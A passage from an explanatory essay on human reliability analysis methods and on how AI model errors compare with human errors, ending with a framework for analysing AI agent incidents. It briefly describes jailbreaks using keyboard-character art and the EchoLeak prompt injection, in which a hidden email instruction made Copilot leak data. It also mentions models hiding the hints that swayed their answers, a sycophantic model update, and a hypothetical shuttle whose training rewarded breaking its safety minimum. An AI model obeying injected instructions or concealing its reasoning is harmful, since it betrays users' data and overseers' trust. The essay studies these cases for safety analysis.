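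| High | 0.505 | 1 in 198 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 in 100 |

If the two are independent, the second checker makes undetected errors 100 times rarer. With high dependence, the second checker only halves them.

The three middle formulas move the probability from N toward 1, by a twentieth of the distance for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. When N is small, it hardly affects the result. Replacing the second technician with one who is a tenth as likely to err (N = 0.001) lowers the high-dependence figure only from 0.505 to 0.5005. The plant would gain far more by having the second check done differently, for example with another instrument.

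Choosing the level of dependence takes judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise considering how close the two tasks are in time, place and function, and how similar the people are. In their example of a tax return, someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same order will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. Dependence is low if the person adds the column from the bottom up the second time, and the two sums are practically independent if the person waits a day. But waiting does not help much if the person misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, because they will tend to misunderstand it again. For repeated checks of one worker's routine job, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between checkers and give no credit for a third checker.

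Dependence between steps sometimes lowers the probability of failure. When a job succeeds only if every step is right, an operator who has done one step correctly is more likely to do the next one correctly. In one worked example with three valves, assuming high dependence instead of none reduces the probability of system failure from 0.051 to 0.038.

The fractions have a weak basis. Swain and Guttmann first placed the levels a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way from zero to complete dependence, but dropped this scheme because even low dependence then dominated the result. They called the present values interim. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

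Yang and Park tried to measure dependence directly, using records of student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. For eight pairs of actions, they calculated how far failing the first action moved the probability of failing the second towards certainty. The results ranged from 20% to 100% of the way, all above THERP's moderate level. The evidence is thin, because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures. They also set N, the probability of the second failure without dependence, at 0.001, a standard value from SPAR-H, reasoning that any rate from the experiment might already include some dependence. But the students failed some of these actions far more often than that. They failed one action in about a third of the trials, and using that rate as N lowers the estimate for one of its pairs from 53% to roughly 30%.

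In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) make the more basic objection that a preset level leaves out the reason for the dependence. Two tasks may fail together because both use the same confusing procedure, or because the first failure leaves the crew with more stress and less time. Cheng and colleagues put such causes into a network of conditional probabilities. A first failure then raises the estimated probability that the procedure is confusing, which raises the estimated probability of the second failure. An analyst can argue about each link, which is hard to do with a label such as "moderate".

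### HEART and SPAR-H

The British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the 1980s as a quicker alternative. The analyst matches the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability. The values run from 0.55, for an unfamiliar task that someone does at speed with no real idea of the consequences, down to 0.00002. Williams also listed 38 error-producing conditions, each with a factor for its greatest likely effect. The analyst picks the conditions that apply and judges what proportion of the full effect is present:

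HEP = nominal probability × the product, over all conditions, of [(factor − 1) × proportion + 1]

The bracket equals 1 when the proportion is 0, so the condition has no effect, and it equals the full factor when the proportion is 1.

Starting the third pump fits the type "shift a system to a new state following procedures, with some checking", which has a nominal error probability of 0.003. Shortage of time has a factor of 11. If the analyst judges the proportion to be 0.4, the probability is multiplied by (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. Inexperience has a factor of 3, so at a proportion of 0.5 the multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The estimated probability of error is therefore 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03.

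By the same calculation, giving the operator enough time would cut the probability of error to 0.006, while replacing him with an experienced operator would cut it only to 0.015.

The proportions are a matter of judgement, because nothing in the task shows whether time is 40% or 80% short. For the same operator, pump and two problems, a colleague who put both proportions at 0.1 would get a probability of 0.007, while another who chose 0.8 for time and 1 for inexperience would get 0.08.

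SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, is the simplest of the three. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the NRC, which published the manual in 2005. The method separates diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) from action, and gives them nominal error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, respectively. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, such as available time, stress, complexity and procedures, and multiplies the nominal probability by a fixed number for each rating. An NRC guide adds two steps, an adjustment for dependence and a check against a minimum value.

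For the third pump, barely adequate time multiplies the action value of 0.001 by 10 and low experience multiplies it by 3, which gives an estimated error probability of 0.03.

| Method | Starting value | Adjustments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.001 and 0.003 for two steps | × 4 for a stressed novice, then a colleague who misses one error in five | 0.003 |
| HEART | 0.003 for the whole task | × 5 for time, × 2 for inexperience | 0.03 |
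| SPAR-H | 0.001 for the action | × 10 for time, × 3 for inexperience | 0.03 |

Most of the tenfold gap arises because THERP counts the colleague's checking separately. Without the colleague, THERP gives 0.016, about half the HEART and SPAR-H figures. HEART includes "some checking" in its task type, and SPAR-H has no separate entry for a checker here.

Multiplication can run away. Suppose the operator must first work out that the automatic backup has failed. For diagnosis, low experience multiplies by 10 instead of 3, so with barely adequate time the product is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, which means certain failure. If the situation is also highly complex, a further factor of 5 takes the "probability" to 5. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors. With M as the product of all the multipliers:

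HEP = nominal × M / [nominal × (M − 1) + 1]

This correction multiplies the odds of failure by M, so the probability stays below 1 however large M is. With M = 500, the result is 5 / 5.99, or 0.83. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* presents the correction as a way to reduce double counting, since factors such as stress and shortage of time overlap. But the correction starts only at the third adverse factor, so making the situation more complex in this example oddly lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.83.

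### Starting from the situation

THERP, HEART and SPAR-H all begin with a task and then adjust for the conditions. Several later methods reverse the order.

Erik Hollnagel published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998. In its basic version, the analyst rates nine working conditions, and the balance of good and bad ones determines how much control the crew has. A crew with "strategic" control has time to plan ahead and fails less than once in 100 actions. A crew with "scrambled" control acts almost at random and fails at least once in ten. These ranges are wide, and Hollnagel intended them for screening.

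A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which the NRC sponsored, is a method for finding "error-forcing contexts", combinations of plant conditions and human factors in which a competent crew would probably do the wrong thing. The probability of failure is the sum, over all such contexts, of the chance that the context arises multiplied by the chance of the unsafe action within it. Suppose a level gauge sticks at "full" in one emergency out of 100, and half of all crews would then shut off the cooling water. That context alone adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the probability of failure. An analyst who started with a typical crew and working gauges, then applied multipliers, would probably miss it. ATHEANA has no tables, so a panel of experts has to estimate both probabilities.

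In the NRC's current method, IDHEAS-ECA, the familiarity of the situation, the quality of the information and the complexity of the task set a base probability of failure for each of the five functions, from detection to teamwork. Other factors, such as noise or fatigue, adjust it. The method calculates the probability of running out of time separately. Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and has 30 minutes available. If the time needed is normally distributed, the crew will be too slow about 2.3% of the time. If the probability of a mental failure is 0.01, the total probability of failure is 1 − (0.99 × 0.977), or about 0.03. The NRC has also replaced the five fixed levels of dependence with a model in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for later actions.

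### Where the numbers come from

The probability of 0.003 for misreading a meter with a pointer, from Swain and Guttmann's THERP handbook, shows how a table value was chosen. In a 1958 British experiment, naval petty officers read power meters aloud from 30 inches away and made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 0.024. The experimenters counted any reading more than one digit out as an error. Plant operators rarely need that precision, and another study suggested that allowing one more digit of error cut the rate about tenfold. Swain and Guttmann therefore reduced the rate to 0.0024. This was close to the 0.003 they had already used in the 1975 reactor study, so they kept 0.003.

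The other figure, 0.25, is the error probability under extreme stress. Air Force crews' reports of in-flight emergencies suggested a rate of about 0.15, although this was calculated per reported incident rather than per opportunity for error. A higher rate came from an Army experiment in which soldiers had to repair a radio while they believed misdirected artillery shells were landing closer and closer. Eight of the 24 panicked and fled. Swain and Guttmann judged that reactor operators had less practice in emergencies than aircrews but more relevant training than recruits, so they chose a value in between. They acknowledged that "this kind of rationale is all we have" until better data arrived.

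Later methods inherited many of these numbers. The SPAR-H manual does not clearly explain where its multipliers came from, but *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of them to THERP. Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

Xing and colleagues concede that many of the older methods lacked a strong basis in data. For IDHEAS-ECA, they searched the literature on human performance inside and outside the nuclear industry and sorted the results into 27 tables. These include error rates from plant operation and simulators, results of psychological experiments, and expert judgements. Each factor's effect has its own table, and other tables cover the lowest error rates that people achieve, dependence, and recovery. This is a much broader range of data than THERP had,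 but someone must still decide whether an error rate from, say, a laboratory study of interruptions applies to a control room.

Simulators ought to provide the most relevant data, and the NRC and the Korean nuclear industry both collect error records from operators in full-scale training simulators. But trained people seldom fail. Yang and Park used students because the professional operators in the same research programme had made hardly any errors on the simplified simulator.

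### Tests against real performance

The best-known test of the older methods is a British study, *The validation of three Human Reliability Quantification techniques* (1997), in which Barry Kirwan and colleagues gave 30 practising assessors descriptions of 30 tasks. Only the researchers knew the real error probabilities. Ten assessors used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a faster method that Kirwan had developed for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant.

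The estimates of 23 of the 30 assessors correlated significantly with the real probabilities. Of all the estimates, 72% were within a factor of ten of the real probability, and 38% were within a factor of three. No method was clearly better than the others.

"Within a factor of ten" is a generous standard, since if the real probability is 0.01, an estimate anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1 passes. Somebody who answered 0.01 every time would pass on every task whose real probability lay in that range. The correlations are therefore better evidence than the 72%, because a constant guess cannot produce them. They show that most assessors could tell error-prone tasks from safe ones. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, since the assessors did not have to work out which errors were possible.

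Two later studies compared predictions with the performance of real crews. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews of licensed operators worked through simulated emergencies in the Halden research reactor's simulator in Norway, and 13 teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted how the crews would do. One emergency was a leak in a steam generator, which the crews had to identify and isolate within a set time. One of the 14 crews was too slow in the easy version. Seven were too slow in the hard version, in which a second fault suppressed the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak. Seven crews also faced a leaking valve whose indicator showed it closed, and none dealt with it in time.

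Most of the analysts ranked the difficult actions as more error-prone than the easy ones, at least roughly, but their probability estimates for the same action commonly differed by more than a factor of ten. Many teams underestimated the probability of error in the hardest actions. The teams that did well had usually worked out in detail what the crew would see and which step of the procedure would mislead them, and this skill mattered more than the choice of formula.

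Because only one team applied most of the methods at Halden, nobody could tell whether a result came from the method or from the team using it. The US HRA Empirical Study was designed to address this problem. Nine teams applied four methods, with at least two teams per method, and predicted the performance of four crews on the training simulator of an American plant. Results from teams using the same method still differed, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. The main cause was again differences in how deeply the teams had analysed the scenario before calculating.

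Neither study could check a small probability. If crews fail an action one time in ten, there is still a 23% chance that 14 crews in a row will get it right. Success by every crew at Halden is therefore consistent with an HEP of 0.1 as well as 0.001, a difference that matters a great deal in a risk assessment. The simulator studies are informative about hard situations, where many crews fail, but the accuracy of the estimates for routine actions remains largely untested.

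### Why regulators use the estimates anyway

An event tree can produce a result only if every branch has a probability. Leaving the crew out amounts to assuming that it never fails or always fails, and either assumption is worse than an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten.

An error of that size often matters less than it seems. With an HEP of 0.03 for the third pump, the accident in the example happens about once in 33,000 years, and with 0.003, about once in 330,000. If all the other accident sequences at the plant add up to one accident in 10,000 years, raising the HEP from 0.003 to 0.03 increases the total accident rate by about a quarter. Analysts can test this by varying the HEP and recalculating the total. Swain and Guttmann report that in the 1975 reactor study, the failure probabilities of some large subsystems barely changed when the analysts substantially altered the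 HEPs.

The estimates are also often used for comparison. Swain and Guttmann thought their figures adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. A regulator who asks whether a new panel is better than the old one needs the ratio of two estimates, and a bias that affects both will mostly cancel out. This works best when the same team makes both estimates, because different teams' estimates vary so much.

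The defence fails when a single human action dominates the risk. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of the NRC's decisions, which was one reason for developing IDHEAS.

### What the arithmetic assumes

All of these calculations rely on a stable population of operators. An HEP is an average over many people with similar training, so it is useful in later years only if the operators then resemble the ones who supplied the data. Swain and Guttmann could use data from sailors of the 1950s because eyesight and attention hardly change between generations. They also relied on plants to keep the population uniform. Their tables describe trained, qualified staff and leave out chronic rule-breakers, because they assumed no plant would tolerate them.

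The analyst must also know which conditions matter and how strongly. Leaving a condition off the list is equivalent to giving it a multiplier of 1. Fixed multipliers imply that stress affects every kind of task equally, and multiplying them together implies that each factor has a separate effect. But the factors tend to occur together, since a crew that is short of time is usually stressed as well. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, examined this problem for SPAR-H.

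Calculating an error rate also requires opportunities that are similar enough to count together. Choosing a switch from a row is much the same task in 1960 and 2020, or in a weapons factory and a power station, but deciding whether a strange set of readings means a leak or a broken gauge is different each time. The tables therefore contain many error rates for tasks like choosing a switch, while the methods that analyze decisions in depth rely on expert judgment.

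The last assumption is that dependence stays limited. Three independent checks that each miss one error in 100 would together miss one in a million. With high dependence between each check and the next, they would miss about one in 400. If all three checkers shared a blind spot, they would miss one in 100, and adding a fourth with the same blind spot would not lower that rate.

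## Do machines make the same kinds of mistakes as people?

Checks on human work rely on knowing how people tend to fail. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and surgical staff count instruments because people lose track of them. Schneier and Sanders (2025) use both examples in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* to argue that such checks may miss language models' errors.

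People mostly err at the edge of what they know, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make more. They err more when they are tired or distracted, and someone who is bad at calculus will often say so. Schneier and Sanders think a language model's errors have none of these features. The errors seem spread over all topics, they come in the same confident tone as correct answers, and they are inconsistent, so a model that can work out what makes a product profitable may still be wrong about what money is. Their essay offers examples rather than measurements, but research from the two years since makes it possible to check each claim.

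### Are the errors scattered?

Most of the evidence is against the claim that machines make the same kinds of mistakes as people. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions of a general-knowledge test by how much text a model generated while reasoning about them. Accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer, and questions that led one model to reason at length tended to do the same for smaller models in its family. Errors therefore cluster on harder questions, as they do in people, but the questions that are hard for a model may not be hard for a person.

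Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, classified errors by kind instead of topic. They sampled about 7,000 wrong answers that 83 models had given on 35 sets of test questions, and had another language model find the first major error in each and sort the results into categories. This produced 17 categories, of which faulty logic was the most common, followed by leaving out something the task required. The mix of errors differed between models. The categories alone are weak evidence that the errors follow a pattern, because a program that has to produce categories will always produce some. The differences between models are more useful, since they suggest that an engineer can learn which errors a particular model tends to make.

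Some machine mistakes still seem odd by human standards. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI released in November 2026, solves very hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. In people, problem-solving and understanding a request usually go together, so a manager would not think to ask a brilliant engineer whether she had understood the assignment. This is one user's impression, but misreading the task is also the fifth most common error category in the study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues.

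### Do people and machines fail on the same cases?

Two observers can have the same error rate and still get different cases wrong. Researchers in vision test for this by showing people and models the same images and comparing the results image by image. Some agreement is inevitable. If a person and a model are each right 90% of the time, and their errors have nothing to do with each other, they will both be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

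κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If chance alone would make the person and the model match on 82% of the images, and they actually match on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Geirhos and his colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time agreed with people only a little more than chance would predict. The classifiers agreed with one another much more, even when their designs differed.

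Models have since become far more accurate. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares how well people and nine models from the past decade understand scenes. The older models did worse than the lowest-ranked people, while the newer group, which includes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the best. Only one type of error, which the study calls spatial dependence, remained in the newer models, and it did the least damage to their descriptions.

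But models can become more accurate without their remaining errors resembling people's. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) reports how closely the pattern of questions that models got wrong correlated with the pattern for people on six chart-reading tests. The researchers also split the human participants into random halves and correlated the two halves' errors. On all six tests, every model's correlation with people was far lower than the correlation between the human halves. GPT-4V was often the closest, but it is now an old model, so the result may not hold for current ones.

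Differences between human and machine errors can improve safety, because a second checker is most useful when it does not miss the same errors as the first. Schneier and Sanders suggest that developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, which existing safeguards would catch more easily. Such mistakes would be easier to anticipate, but a human checker would also be more likely to overlook them.

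### How often do models guess?

The claim about confidence was a fair description of most models when Schneier and Sanders wrote, and it now depends heavily on the model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of 3,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, in which a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

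hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A model that always answers when it lacks the fact scores near 100%, and one that always declines scores 0%. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the 40 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best overall score, had a hallucination rate of 88%. By the autumn of 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. OpenAI's models improved less. Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 92% and its successor GPT-6 Astra at 51%, with slightly more correct answers. (The firm removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, so rates from before and after that date are only roughly comparable.)

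The model with the most right answers is not necessarily the safest to rely on. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 68%, but a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving aside partly right answers, roughly one in four of the answers Fable gave was wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's.

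An organisation that uses Carbon can treat a refusal as a warning and pass the question to a person. With Fable it would get this warning much less often. Because models differ, no single guessing rate applies to machines in general, and a rate measured for one model may not hold for its successor. The rate also covers only factual recall. It measures whether a model declines when it should, but not its calibration, which is whether, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

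### Constant and variable error

The claim about inconsistency is the hardest of the three to judge by impression, because people are inconsistent too. The accident coders in Ergai's study agreed with their own answers from two weeks earlier only slightly more than with each other's. Human-factors researchers have long measured inconsistency by separating constant error (how far someone is off on average) from variable error (how much their attempts scatter around that average).

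Suppose two bus drivers try to stop exactly at a white line. One always stops 50 cm past it. The other stops 50 cm past it half the time and 50 cm short the other half. The first driver has a constant error of 50 cm and no variable error, and the second has no constant error and a variable error of 50 cm. The average squared distance from the line is 2,500 cm² for both, because

average squared error = constant error² + variable error²

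The first driver can correct the error by learning to aim half a metre shorter, but this would not help the second, who may need a brake that responds more evenly.

Hägele and colleagues apply the same split to AI models, using the statistical terms bias and variance. They ask one model the same question at least 30 times, with different random choices in each run, and measure the share of its error that comes from variance, which they call error-incoherence. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same error every time, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction.

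A question with four options shows how the measure works. This example uses squared error, which is simpler than the logarithmic measure Hägele and colleagues mainly use and gave them similar results. Each answer counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A right answer therefore has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 2, with 1 from the option wrongly chosen and 1 from the right option missed. A model that picks the same wrong option in every run has an error of 2, all of it bias. If another model picks the right option in 40% of runs and each wrong option in 20%, its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so the bias part is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The remaining 0.72 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6.

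Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Difficulty explains part of this, because models reason longer on hard questions. But when the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much less consistent, although about equally accurate.

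Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but size had a mixed effect on how consistent those errors were. The larger models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The larger models seemed to learn the goal before they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

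Variance can make up a larger share of error even as random error falls. If bias falls from 0.20 to 0.03 and variance from 0.20 to 0.07, the share of variance rises from 50% to 70%, although random error has fallen by about two-thirds. Hägele and colleagues expect capable systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. However, they tested models from 2025 on tasks with clear right answers, and they note that bias could dominate where the training itself rewards the wrong thing.

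Within those limits, the results support Schneier and Sanders on inconsistency, especially in long and difficult tasks. This means an accident investigator can learn little about the cause of a failure from a single run. But the investigator can often run a model through the same situation 30 times to see whether the error recurs, which isn't possible with the person at the roundabout.

### Anchoring, framing and other biases

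The biases that Tversky and Kahneman described are constant errors with a known direction. If models had the same biases, an analyst could use the human list to predict where they will go wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short management decisions, five for each of six biases. Every decision had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant feature that sways people, such as an arbitrary number. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times in every setting, for a total of 12,350 calls. The score for a bias is the shift in the average answer divided by the length of the answer scale, and it is positive if the shift is in the same direction as in people.

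| Bias | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | As in people, in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | Reversed in all seven |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Reversed in all seven, but very uneven between decisions |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | Reversed in all seven, but could be chance |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Reversed in all seven, but could be chance |
| Availability | −0.035 | No reliable effect |

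The anchoring score means that an irrelevant number shifted the average answer about 1.6 points towards itself on an 11-point scale. Framing also affected the models, but in the opposite direction from people. People tend to prefer the safe option when a description counts the lives saved and to gamble when it counts the deaths, even if the outcomes are identical. A reversed score isn't always an error, though. Someone who simply picks the option with the best average outcome, and doesn't fear losses more than they value gains, would also get a negative score for loss aversion.

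Earlier studies found more resemblance. *CogBias* (2026) cites two from 2024, by Echterhoff and colleagues and by Itzhak and colleagues, in which models showed framing effects comparable to those in people. Kraishan tested newer models and scored them differently, and either difference could explain the change. Studies also use "framing" to mean different things. *FramingQA* (2026) describes language models as highly susceptible to framing, but its questions name one of the possible answers, sometimes a wrong one, as in "Why is the left corridor the safe one?" when the safe corridor is on the right. A model that accepts the premise has been misled by a false statement, which is a different fault from responding differently to two true descriptions of the same outcome.

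Anchoring is the best-supported similarity between machine and human mistakes. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate prices with each other and told the sellers to use anchoring. It influenced the models much as it influences people. Models that reason at length before answering were less affected, and the researchers suggest that the reasoning reduces the effect.

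Kraishan found no such benefit. No reasoning model in the four families was less biased than the comparable model without reasoning, and bias did not reliably fall as reasoning got longer. This evidence is weaker than the number of calls suggests, because only Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusted its reasoning to the limits Kraishan set, and even it averaged no more than about 620 tokens (word fragments). GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five decisions, but by less than a tenth, and the reduction could be due to chance. Every model in the study is weaker than the best models of late 2026, so it is uncertain how far anchoring persists in those.

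An analyst using a list of human errors would therefore be right to look for anchoring but would expect framing effects in the wrong direction. Schneier and Sanders describe a similar mixture in the tricks that get models to break their rules. Some would also work on people, such as claiming that a request is only a joke. But models have also answered dangerous questions, such as how to build a bomb, because the key word was drawn with keyboard characters, which would not persuade a person.

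### Can a model catch its own errors?

In human reliability analysis, analysts give credit for recovery, as they did for the colleague in the pump example, who missed one error in ten in normal conditions. To give similar credit to a model that checks its own work, they need to know how much of the model's error is constant and how much is variable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has 100 tasks. It always fails five of them in the same way, and it fails another ten half the time, with the same wrong result each time. One run then contains ten errors on average, five of each kind. If a second run serves as the check, and any difference between the runs raises an alarm, the check misses all five constant errors and, on average, half of the variable ones. It therefore misses 7.5 errors out of ten, where the human colleague would miss one. Even THERP's formula for high dependence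 would give only 5.5.

Averaging over more runs reduces only variable error. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of one OpenAI model over groups of up to 32 runs, and the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group while the bias stayed the same. Schneier and Sanders similarly recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words, which people would not put up with. The method suits questions better than actions, because an agent cannot average over several attempts at something it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

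A model can also review its reasoning within a single run, and developers have seen models go back and correct a step. Hägele and colleagues think this explains why allowing more reasoning made errors slightly more consistent in most of their models. Schneier and Sanders say that making a model double-check its work helps somewhat, but warn that the model may instead produce a plausible but false justification. Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. Kraishan cites a study in which Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints that changed their answers, and found that the models mentioned the hints in their written reasoning less than half the time.

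Of the 17 categories of error that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found, failure to notice a mistake is the rarest. This ranking doesn't measure how often models miss their own errors, because the researchers classified each answer by its first major error. If a model miscalculates in one line and overlooks the mistake in the next five, the case counts as a miscalculation. To estimate how often models recover from errors, a researcher would have to count the errors a model makes in each answer, including those it corrects.

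Until such figures exist, it seems safer to give little credit to a model's checks of its own work and more to checks that rely on something other than the model, such as a test the code has to pass. A different model may also help, to the extent that it doesn't make the same errors as the first.

### Who copes better with the unexpected?

Osborne and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people can react safely to situations nobody foresaw, whereas machine intelligence is "typically very narrow" and performs poorly outside its task.

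The second half of this argument no longer applies to the best AI agents. The ARC-AGI-3 test measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar abstract puzzles. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026. It was more efficient than the human benchmark on 96% of the levels and, on average, needed about half as many actions as people.

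That score came from a run with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. With the standard harness, the same model scored 62.7%. Engineers who want to know how a system handles novelty therefore have to test the model together with the software around it, because changing either can alter the result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also points out that its puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. A roundabout is not like that, and a wrong move in a puzzle only adds a few extra actions. Osborne and colleagues were concerned with safe reactions, which a test of efficiency does not measure. The result also does not extend to the shuttles and delivery robots they had in mind, which may run much smaller programs and have a second or two to respond.

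The first half of the argument overstates how well people handle surprises. Many of the licensed crews in the Halden simulator failed when their instruments misled them, even though they were working in their own field. People do have an advantage in situations outside any training, such as meeting a cyclist who is carrying a mirror, because they know what mirrors and cyclists are. The best language models now have much of that general knowledge too. The comparison therefore has to test a particular machine on a particular kind of surprise, and test the people it would replace in the same situations.

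## Can human error categories explain an incident caused by a machine's decision?

Test results show how often a model goes wrong, but an investigator has to explain one particular event. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt human factors methods for this purpose, citing aviation's use of HFACS as an example. They treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes that began long before the harmful act. The chain starts with the choices of the people who built the agent, continues through the circumstances in which someone used it, and ends with errors in how it handled the task.

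### A chain of causes for AI agents

System factors are whatever stays the same from one use of an agent to the next. They include the training data, the feedback people gave on the model's answers, the training method, and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions. They also include the scaffolding, the software that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Such a fault resembles one of Reason's latent failures and can underlie a whole class of incidents.

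Contextual factors vary with how the system is used, and can include vague instructions, a broken tool or false information on a web page. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that usually gives good advice because it can look up a customer's past orders. When the order database limits the number of requests, the agent gives generic advice instead, and an investigator who examined only the model would miss the cause. When it is unclear whether a factor belongs to the system or the context, they advise choosing the category that leads to a useful correction.

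Cognitive errors are the errors closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues base four of them on the functions in the NRC's IDHEAS methods, leaving out teamwork. Their example is a coding assistant that has to add Stripe, an online payment service, to a web application.

- Observation fails if the assistant overlooks a route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding fails if it misreads what a subscription involves and so writes no code to bill customers repeatedly.
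- Decision-making fails if it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made components are safer.
- Action execution fails if it leaves out proper error handling as it writes the code.

In the last case, the failure belongs under decision-making if the assistant never planned any error handling. The finished code doesn't show whether it did, because the code looks the same either way.

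Ezell and colleagues define "cognitive" errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour. They do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind or that the four steps match what happens inside it. The labels are meant to help investigators form hypotheses. For example, some models comply with a harmful request in encoded text that they would refuse in plain English. An investigator who classifies this as an error of understanding has a reason to look for related failures, such as tasks that a model does well in English and badly in other languages.

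They also apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. The system factor was scaffolding that filtered neither the incoming instructions nor the outgoing data, and the contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and followed the hidden commands anyway. Public information doesn't show which happened, just as the video of the roundabout could not show what the driver intended.

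The framework is a proposal with worked examples. Ezell and colleagues report no test of whether two investigators would classify the same incident the same way, which investigators using HFACS had trouble doing.

### The roundabout with a shuttle in place of the bus

Suppose an automated shuttle, with nobody aboard who can drive, takes over the bus route and has the same accident. Reason's categories would still give the investigator five possibilities to check, but most of the remedies would change.

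| Category | Remedy for the driver | Possible meaning for the shuttle | Remedy for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A pedal with more grip | The software orders a stop, but the shuttle rolls forward | Repair the brake control |
| Lapse | Practise a fixed sequence of looks | An overloaded computer drops the second scan | Reserve processing time for the scan |
| Rule-based mistake | Practise looking for bicycles as well as cars | Training contained few cyclists, so the shuttle enters when no car is coming | Add examples of cyclists, retrain and test again |
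| Knowledge-based mistake | Clearer lane markings | The repainted lanes no longer match the stored map | Update the map, or close the route until someone has |
| Violation | A timetable that drivers can keep | Training rewarded punctuality so strongly that the shuttle enters gaps below its specified minimum | Change the reward, or enforce the minimum with separate software |

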